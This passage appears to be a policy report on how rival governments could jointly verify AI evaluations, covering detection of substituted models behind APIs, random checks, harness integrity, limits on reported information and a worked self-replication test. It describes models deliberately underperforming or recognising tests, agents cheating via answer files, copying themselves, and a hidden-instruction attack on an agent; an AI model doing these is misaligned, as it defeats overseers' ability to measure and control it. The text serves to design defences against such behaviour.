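Under query access the testers see only text, so they have to look for statistical signs that a different model is answering. Most research on this concerns companies that charge for one model and secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. Asking the model what it is does not help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could often name their family and developer, but gave reliable technical details less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make a model claim to be another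 company's.

Cai and colleagues also trained programs to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed copy. The programs were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% when they compared entirely different models.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, describes a newer method that does much better. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own computer and calculates how likely that model would be to write each of the service's answers. Honest services use different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less likely. A substitute model instead produces individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The method corrects for the overall shift and counts the very unlikely answers that remain.

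The researchers tried it on 26 services that appeared honest, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. They then mixed in answers from other models. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected the mixture when the claimed model was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and the services used ordinary settings.

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
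| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The median detection rate with 10% replaced was 99% across all 16 combinations of models and settings. Two older methods detected nothing when the researchers adapted them to the same conditions. But the last two rows matter most for a test between states. Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the same model, and a government that wanted to cheat would probably use a close relative rather than a competitor's product. It could also imitate the real model's style. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) cites a technique that trains a weaker model to copy the telltale answers of a stronger one.

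API-TAIL also requires the weights of the claimed model, which testers of a closed model do not have. They could instead buy ordinary access to the public version, perhaps through a partner in a third country, and compare its answers with those they received in the test. If the model is not yet on sale, they could save the test answers and compare them after its release, though the company may have changed the model by then.

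### How many random checks are enough?

Testers do not have to check every session. Suppose the owner uses a substitute in 10% of sessions, and checking such a session always exposes the substitute. The chance that 20 random checks all miss is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of catching the owner is about 88%. With 29 checks, it rises to about 95%.

The next table adds how much the owner gains, assuming that the real model would score 40% and the substitute fails every task.

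| Sessions with a substitute | Reported score | Chance that 20 checks catch it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.6% | 18% | 299 |
| 10% | 36% | 88% | 29 |
| 25% | 30% | 99.7% | 11 |
| 50% | 20% | Over 99.9% | 5 |

An owner who wants to change the score a lot has to cheat often, so a few checks will probably catch the cheating. They are less likely to catch an owner hiding a dangerous ability that appears in only a few sessions. If the model would succeed at three of 200 tasks and the owner can guess which three, the owner needs to replace only 1.5% of the sessions. Testers should therefore check every session on the most dangerous tasks and a random sample of the rest.

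Less reliable checks also require a larger sample. If each check exposes only 70% of substitutes, 20 checks have a 77% chance of detecting a 10% substitution rate, and the testers need 42 checks for a 95% chance. Checks can also flag honest sessions by mistake. If each check does so 1% of the time, 29 checks have a 25% chance of producing at least one false accusation. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on a second, more careful check to run before anyone claims to have found cheating.

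The owner must not know in advance which sessions the testers will check. The two sides could let the whole test finish and have the owner publish a fingerprint of each session's record. They would choose the sessions only after that, and the owner would then prove that the agreed model had produced those answers. Checking only a sample also greatly reduces the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs. At FlashProve's speed, proving 29 of 1,000 answers would take about half an hour on one GPU instead of 16 hours.

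The two sides can randomly choose which session to check without trusting each other. Each picks a secret number, combines it with random characters so that nobody can guess it, and sends the other a fingerprint of the combination. They then reveal both numbers and add them. If one side picked 731 and the other 512, the sum is 1,243, and its last three digits tell them to check session 243 of the 1,000. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot control the result.

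### Deliberate underperformance

A model may score below its real ability because its developer designed it to, or because it recognises the test and behaves differently. In either case, the fingerprint of its weights would still match and every random check would pass.

The host's incentives are worse than in a warhead inspection. A host that has promised to dismantle warheads wants the inspector to confirm that they are real, and faking a warhead takes work. A host whose model is tested for dangerous abilities usually wants the model to score poorly, and a model can do so in many ways that look unintentional.

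A score well below chance suggests that a model is underperforming on purpose. A model that guesses at random on 200 four-choice questions should get about 50 right. Guessing would almost never produce a score as low as 20, so a model that scored 20 probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. But this check catches only clumsy underperformance, because a model that deliberately scored 50 would appear to be guessing.

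Testers can also compare tasks that need similar skills. If a model repairs 80% of the flaws in one set of programs but finds only 5% of the flaws in another set of similar difficulty, testers should investigate the gap. It may have an innocent explanation, such as safeguards that treat searching for flaws as an attack. Agents in the allied tests also failed many harmless tasks for technical reasons, so testers cannot treat every surprising failure as a sign that a model is holding back.

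Further training is a stronger check. A few worked examples may bring out an ability the model already has, while a model that lacks the ability would need to learn much more. But the testers would need the weights, or an owner willing to train the model under their supervision. Successful training would also produce a more dangerous model, and both sides would have to watch it being destroyed.

The most useful evidence of underperformance is often in the records of failed attempts, where a reader may see an agent find the right approach and then drop it for no clear reason. An enclave that releases only a score hides these records, so stronger protection for the model leaves less evidence of underperformance. The two sides could compromise by drawing 20 failed attempts at random and letting two experts from each country read them in a sealed room.

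None of these checks can prove that a model has no further ability. Customers will provide another check if the model is about to go on sale, but not if it stays secret. Suppose an owner reports a score of 5% and customers using ordinary methods reach 60% within a month. The other government would have good reason to doubt the owner's next report, and an owner who expects this has less to gain from a false score.

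### Questions known in advance

The owner should publish the fingerprint of the weights before the testers load their questions, so that it cannot train the model on them.

This works only if the questions are new. Comparing scores on old and new questions can expose a leak, but testers need enough of both. In the earlier example, leaked questions raised a model's score from 40% to 58%. With 100 old and 100 new questions, that 18-point gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence of a leak. With 30 of each, the same gap is only 1.4 times its standard error, and chance could easily explain it.

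An operator may also recognise a test without seeing the exact questions beforehand. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest service could detect well-known test questions and send them to a different model from the one customers get. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) gives the same warning about unusual queries designed for audits. Testers can avoid this by writing questions that look like ordinary requests. This is easy when testing for invented legal citations, but questions about nerve agents will always stand out.

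The owner needs protection too, because the testers could choose only questions they know the model gets wrong. To prevent this, the two sides can agree on the mix of subjects and let the testers write a large pool of questions. The testers publish a fingerprint of the pool, and the two sides draw questions from it with the same random numbers they use to choose sessions. The testers then cannot pick which questions are drawn or change the pool later.

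### A harness that both sides can inspect

Whoever controls the harness can change the score without altering the model or the questions. They could cut answers short, withhold a tool or mark some correct answers wrong. Honest mistakes can also change the score, as when the Singaporean and American teams got different scores on the same school mathematics test.

Both sides should inspect the code that marks the answers and use attestation to confirm that the test runs it. They should also try the marking code on answers whose marks they already know. Suppose someone has altered the code so that it rejects 10% of correct answers at random. If the testers plant 50 correct answers among the real ones, the chance that the code accepts all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

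Planted answers would not reveal a marker that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase. Publishing the code, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for verification tools, would let outsiders look for such a backdoor. A backdoor is also harder to hide in a short program with few options.

In the warhead protocol, inspectors choose some of the host's detectors for the inspection and can take others home to examine. After a measurement, they can expose a used detector again to confirm that it still works. AI testers could add a similar check by running the harness on an open-weight model before and after the secret test. If the open-weight model's score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the set-up has changed.

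### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A model's score, unlike the mass of plutonium in a warhead, depends on who measures it. Testers choose the prompts, the tools and how long the model can work, and the British tests with higher token limits showed that such choices affect the score. Two governments could therefore agree that nobody cheated and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

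Another difference is that AI models can be copied. When a country dismantles a warhead in front of inspectors, it has one warhead fewer. Deleting a model in front of them proves little, because the country may have another copy of the weights elsewhere. Testing one copy can show what it does, but not how many copies exist or who has them.

A developer can also change a model the day after the test by training it further or connecting it to better tools. A fingerprint reveals any change to the weights, but it cannot distinguish a spelling fix from a new hacking skill, and it does not cover tools. If a company updates its model every month, the result may be out of date within weeks. The two sides would have to agree on which changes require a new test, and they would depend on the company to report those changes.

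There is also no standard safe model to use as a reference. Two governments could use an open-weight model instead, since both already have it. For example, an owner might claim that its closed model is no better at hacking than a named open-weight one. With 200 tasks per model and success rates near 40%, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. It could therefore rule out a large advantage but not a small one, and only if the closed model was not deliberately underperforming.

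The nuclear methods work better for the narrower question of whether a company is running the same model that the two sides tested. Inspectors with access to the machines can answer it with a fingerprint and some random checks, without querying the model.

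## Deciding what is reported, with a worked example

After a test, the two governments can release anything from every word the model wrote to a single yes or no. A fuller report lets readers check more of the work but gives a rival more to use. The governments should agree on what the report will include before the test, because whoever sees a bad result first will want to shorten it.

### How much each form can carry

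Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model passes or fails each one. A report with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information, where one bit is the amount learned from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Report | Most it can carry | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts (200 answers of 1,000 tokens) | About 3.3 million bits | Train a model on the answers |
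| Pass or fail for each question | 200 bits | Find the model's strong and weak subjects |
| Total score, from 0 to 200 | About 7.65 bits | Compare the model with its own |
| One of five bands | About 2.3 bits | Make a rough comparison |
| Yes or no against a threshold | 1 bit | Learn whether the model has reached one level |

A total of 40 passes on 200 questions fits about 2 × 10⁴² patterns of passes and failures, so a rival that sees only the total cannot tell which questions the model passed. But a total of 0 or 200 reveals the result of every question.

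Bits measure the amount of information but not its importance. One bit about whether a model can hack into power stations may be more useful to a rival than 200 bits about invented legal citations.

Evaluators sometimes protect individual models by reporting on many at once. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, presents trends from tests that began in November 2023. Combining results would not work for a test of two models, because each government could subtract its own model's score from the total to get the other's.

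Short reports also make errors harder to find. The allied institutes discovered why their mathematics scores differed by reading each other's records, and a yes-or-no result would have hidden the problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to keep all inputs and outputs, the automatic marker's judgements, the model version and the settings. Rivals can keep such records without showing them to each other. They could encrypt the records so that opening them requires a key from each government, agree on which disputes would justify opening them, and destroy them after a year.

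Published advice on how much to share seems to conflict. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators share enough information for others to understand and trust a result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving outside assessors only the minimum they need. A joint test can satisfy both if the people who check the work see more than the people who receive the result.

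### Why the number of answers matters

A rival that can keep asking yes-or-no questions can work out the exact score. Suppose the model scored 43, and the rival chooses a new threshold after each answer. It asks whether the score is at least 100 (no), then 50 (no), 25 (yes), 37 (yes), 43 (yes), 46 (no) and 44 (no), which leaves only 43. Each answer removes about half of the remaining scores, so eight answers are always enough to identify one of the 201 possible scores (2⁸ = 256).

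The two sides should therefore fix the thresholds and the number of rounds beforehand. They should also limit the results reported for parts of the test, since a separate answer for each subject would reveal the model's weak points.

The decision about what to report should also cover later tests. If the governments test each new model monthly and report only a yes or no on whether it has a certain ability, they release only 12 bits a year. But those answers show the month in which a model first gained the ability, and a rival could use that date to work out which change in training produced it.

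### Certainty near a threshold

A yes or no can look more certain than it is. If a model's true success rate is p and a test has n independent questions, the standard error of its score is

√[p(1 − p)/n]

The 95% margin is about 1.96 times the standard error. With a true rate of 20% and 200 questions, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the model will usually score between 14.5% and 25.5%. A score slightly above or below a 20% threshold is therefore weak evidence of which side the true rate is on.

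| True success rate | Chance of scoring at least 20% |
|---|---|
| 15% | 3% |
| 18% | 26% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 22% | 78% |
| 25% | 96% |

Testers would need about 1,540 questions to reduce the margin of error to 2 points, and more if the questions resembled one another. Suppose the 200 questions come in 20 groups of ten, each group about the same computer, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The margin then grows from 5.5 to about 10.7 points.

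The governments also have to decide which kind of accuracy the threshold applies to. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Repeating the same 200 questions can measure accuracy on those questions very precisely. A government worried about real attacks needs to know the model's accuracy on the wider set, because attackers will not limit themselves to the test's questions.

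NIST also tried a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is, using results from 22 models. It often gave narrower margins of error but relied on more assumptions. The method needs the result for every question, but rivals could do the calculation inside the sealed machine and release only the conclusion.

Many evaluators have not routinely reported such margins. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found them "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests. In a programme launched in July 2026, NIST runs developers' models on unseen data and plans to publish a measure of uncertainty with each score, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026).

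One remedy is to add a middle band, which the testers could report as "too close to call". On the 200-question test, the 95% interval lies wholly below 20% if the model passes 30 questions or fewer, and wholly above it if the model passes 53 or more, so the middle band would run from 31 to 52. That is narrower than either of the other bands, so this result would reveal the score more precisely. An owner who wants to hide the score can ask to combine the middle band with one of its neighbours.

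The testers could also run a second test with 200 new questions, which would reduce the margin for the combined score to 3.9 points. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests often concentrate on results close to a decision threshold. The two sides should agree beforehand on when to repeat the test, so that neither can demand a repeat just because it dislikes the result.

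### What added noise can protect

Statisticians sometimes add random noise to a published total so that nobody can work out one person's data from it. Differential privacy is a way to do this with a measurable guarantee.

On the 200-question test, changing one result changes the total by at most 1. The sealed machine could add noise to the total, drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. If the scale of the noise is 2, its standard deviation is about 2.8 questions. Someone who already knew the other 199 results could then use the noisy total to raise or lower their odds that the model passed the last question by a factor of at most e^(1/2), or about 1.65.

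This protects individual questions well. It would weaken the attack Bricman describes, in which an owner changes one answer at a time and watches the total.

The noise does not hide the model's overall ability. A hospital survey is meant to publish the average while protecting each patient's record, but a model's owner may want to keep the average secret. A model with a 20% success rate passes about 40 questions and one with a 60% rate passes about 120, and noise of two or three questions cannot hide a gap of 80. To protect that gap as well as it protects a single question, the noise would need a scale of 160 and a standard deviation of about 226 questions, which is more than the whole test contains and would make the published total useless.

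Noise also makes a decision near a threshold slightly less certain. In the example, it raises the 95% margin from 5.5 to 6.2 points. The number of reports must still be limited, because if the machine released the same total 50 times with fresh noise, a rival could average the results and reduce the noise to about 0.4 questions.

### Who learns the result, and when

Government testers already hold back much of what they find. The British AI Safety Institute said it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and aimed to publish only some of its results. When it released its first results in May 2024, it referred to five models by colour instead of name, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). For its ARIA series of evaluations, NIST decides beforehand how much to make public.

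The most detailed published rules are for biology tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information into three tiers:

- **Public:** the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations.
- **Trusted networks:** detailed threat models, detailed methods and how testers enhanced the model.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses, training data and private question sets.

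A rival government does not belong to a trusted network, so under these rules it would normally get only the public tier. A joint test gives it somewhat more, and the two sides should list each addition.

#### Telling the developer first

Testers who find a weakness usually tell the developer first. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a hidden instruction to the agent could take over the computer session about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI, which was testing safeguards against biological misuse, sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports and met its staff roughly every week.

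The Forum would keep a specific weakness private until the developer fixes it, or for a set time such as 12 months. When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, it also reports them privately first, with a flexible timetable. Rivals would do better with fixed dates, because each side might suspect the other of using an extension to exploit the flaw.

Delaying publication keeps a weakness from the public but not from the testers who found it. If those testers work for a rival state, the developer needs the details the same day. It is safer still if the rival's testers never see the successful attacks.

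#### When a model crosses a threshold

Many AI companies' safety policies require further safeguards and a review of the remaining risk when a model crosses a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says researchers may then choose to publish only general information, such as the overall level of risk. It also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim.

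Both ideas are reasonable for a company's own publications, but together they would cause trouble between rivals. If a good result came with ten pages of evidence and a bad one with a single line, the length of the report alone would reveal the result. A delay that applied only to bad results would reveal them too. Rivals should therefore use the same form and the same dates whatever the result.

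They can write the possible statements in advance. The allied network's guide recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and draft the results report before they get access to the model. For rivals, the draft should also say what each government will do if its model crosses the threshold. The owner's government could promise to add safeguards and to confirm by a set date that it has done so. It need not describe the safeguards, because a description could help someone get around them.

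### A worked example: can a model copy itself?

The countries, dates and agreed limits in this example are invented. The probabilities are calculated from those invented numbers.

Country A and Country B are rivals, and each has a company that sells a leading closed model. The two countries want to know whether each side's newest model can copy itself to other machines without permission. They have already tested open-weight models together and can reproduce each other's results.

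#### Defining success

The two governments first have to agree on what counts as a copy. Raizada and Chavarria (2025), in *SOCK*, require a copy that runs, and they also look at whether the copying persists and works on different computer systems. The governments adopt a similar rule. A copy counts if it runs on a machine the agent had no permission to use and still runs after the original has shut down and the new machine has restarted.

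They might learn nothing new from an easier test. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that AI systems had already completed the whole task, whereas earlier evaluations had tested only parts of it. If that is right, any strong model would probably pass a test that required only a running copy.

The governments also decide to test ability rather than behaviour. The harness instructs the agent to copy itself, so a success does not show that the model would do this unasked. They accept this limit because software can mark the result. In a test of behaviour, people would have to read the records and judge whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

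#### Choosing the models

The governments define "newest" as the newest model that each company has on sale on 1 March. This excludes unreleased models.

Each company supplies a version of its model that rarely refuses requests. Its weights differ from those of the public version, so the teams cannot link the two by matching fingerprints. Instead, they give both versions the same 100 harmless system administration tasks. With success rates near 80%, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 11 percentage points, so the test is invalid if the public version leads by more than that.

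A company could still train its special version to fail only at copying. Some of the harmless tasks make this harder because they are single steps in the copying process, such as moving a large file or restarting a program. If the model can do every step but never completes the whole task, the teams have a reason to investigate.

#### Rehearsing in the open

Both teams then run the full test on one open-weight model from each country and share every record. They use these runs to choose the prompts and tools, and set a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt.

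They practise on 100 simulated networks that they will not use in the final test. The allied network's guide calls using the final questions to adjust evaluation methods one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The guide covers tests without agents but says many of its practices apply to agents too.

If an open-weight model succeeds on more than 5% of the practice networks, the governments make the task harder or cancel the test. Anyone could already download a model with that level of ability, so there would be little point in taking a risk to test closed models for it.

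#### Building the simulation

Each government writes 300 networks of ten simulated machines. The sealed computer draws 100 networks from each government's set, and each closed model gets one attempt at each of the 200 networks drawn.

The machines in a test network have publicly known weaknesses, such as old software and passwords left in files. The governments do not include secret flaws or copies of real companies' systems, so the test measures planning and persistence more than advanced hacking, and the result reveals less about military uses.

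The agent has to copy the files of a small open-weight model, which stand in for its own weights, and start that model elsewhere. Because the agent never handles its own weights, it could not take the company's model with it even if it got out of the simulation. But a small model is easier to move than a large one, so the test may overstate the danger, and the final statement should mention this.

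#### Running and marking the test

The test takes place in a jointly guarded room in a third country, with no outside connection. The governments buy the computers together and use secure enclaves to keep the staff from reading the models or the networks. Enclaves large enough for each side's newest model may not exist yet. If they do not, Country A and Country B should postpone the test or agree in writing to rely on the guards alone.

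Staff see only how many attempts have finished. The marking program sends each copy a random sentence and compares the reply with the stand-in model's normal reply. It repeats this check after the restart.

Agents sometimes cheat, for example by using an answer file left in the test environment. Another program therefore searches the records for cheating and for remarks by the agent that it thinks it is being tested. The teams check this program on the rehearsal records, which people from both countries can read. Finding no such remarks would not prove that the model was unaware of the test.

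#### Writing the report

For each model, the computer releases one of three outcomes: "clearly below 5%", "not clearly below 5%" or "invalid". The result carries at most 1.6 bits of information per model. The governments chose a low threshold because a copying agent can keep trying. With a 5% success rate, it would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

A model gets the first outcome only if it succeeds on three networks or fewer.

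| True success rate | Chance of "clearly below 5%" |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% |
| 1% | 86% |
| 2% | 43% |
| 5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | Under 0.01% |

A model with a true success rate of 2% will fail to be cleared more than half the time. The governments accept this because wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be worse. Failing to be cleared can mean anything from a borderline result to success on every network, so neither side learns how far the other's model is above the threshold.

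#### Releasing the result

| Day | Who receives what |
|---|---|
| 0 | Each company and its own government receive the outcome for their model, plus records of attempts on networks that their own country wrote |
| 30 | Both governments receive both outcomes |
| 90 | The governments publish a joint statement, using wording they signed before the test |

Each company can study the records to learn how its model succeeded, but it does not see the other country's networks. It then has 30 days to add safeguards, such as closer monitoring of agents that move large files, before the rival government learns the outcome.

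On day 0, the guards also put sealed copies of both outcomes in a safe that the third country controls. The third country opens the safe on day 30, so neither government can withdraw after learning that its model did badly.

If a model is "not clearly below 5%", its government confirms by day 90 that the company has added safeguards. It does not have to withdraw the model. Either government may ask for one repeat of the whole test, using 200 of the 400 unused networks.

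#### What still leaks, and signs of failure

| Part of the test | What still leaks | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Each team's skill with prompts and tools | The teams cannot explain a difference in their scores |
| Networks | Which defences each government thinks are realistic | Agents succeed almost only on one country's networks |
| Models | Rough size, from the memory and GPUs they need | The special version does much worse than the public one on harmless tasks |
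| Run | How long each attempt takes | An open-weight model's score changes sharply between the start and end of the test |
| Marking | Nothing beyond the outcome, if the program works | The program rejects working copies planted by the teams |
| Report | Up to 1.6 bits per model, or 3.2 after one repeat | Someone learns an outcome before the agreed day |

The outcomes may also reveal more than their size suggests. If only Country A's model gets the good outcome, Country A learns that Country B's model is probably better at working alone for long periods, an ability that is useful in many other tasks.

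#### When to stop

Until the companies load their models, either government can leave without giving a reason. It should leave if its company objects, the other side will not allow the equipment to be inspected, or the other side's officials say they will use the result to justify sanctions.

After loading, either side can stop the test only for a reason on an agreed list. The list includes an unexplained radio signal, software that does not match its fingerprint, and an agent that reaches equipment outside its simulated network. Nobody has seen a score yet, so stopping does not suggest that a model was doing badly. If either side stops the test, both teams watch the drives being shredded. If an agent may have reached a real system outside the room, the governments use their emergency channel at once instead of waiting for day 30.

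After the outcomes are shared, the main danger is that one country will ask for a little more detail. Country B might ask whether Country A's model also scored below 10%, or which networks it succeeded on. Country A should refuse, even if the answer would make its model look safe, because answering would make the next request harder to refuse. If Country B insists, or publishes Country A's outcome before day 90, Country A should not agree to repeat the evaluation.
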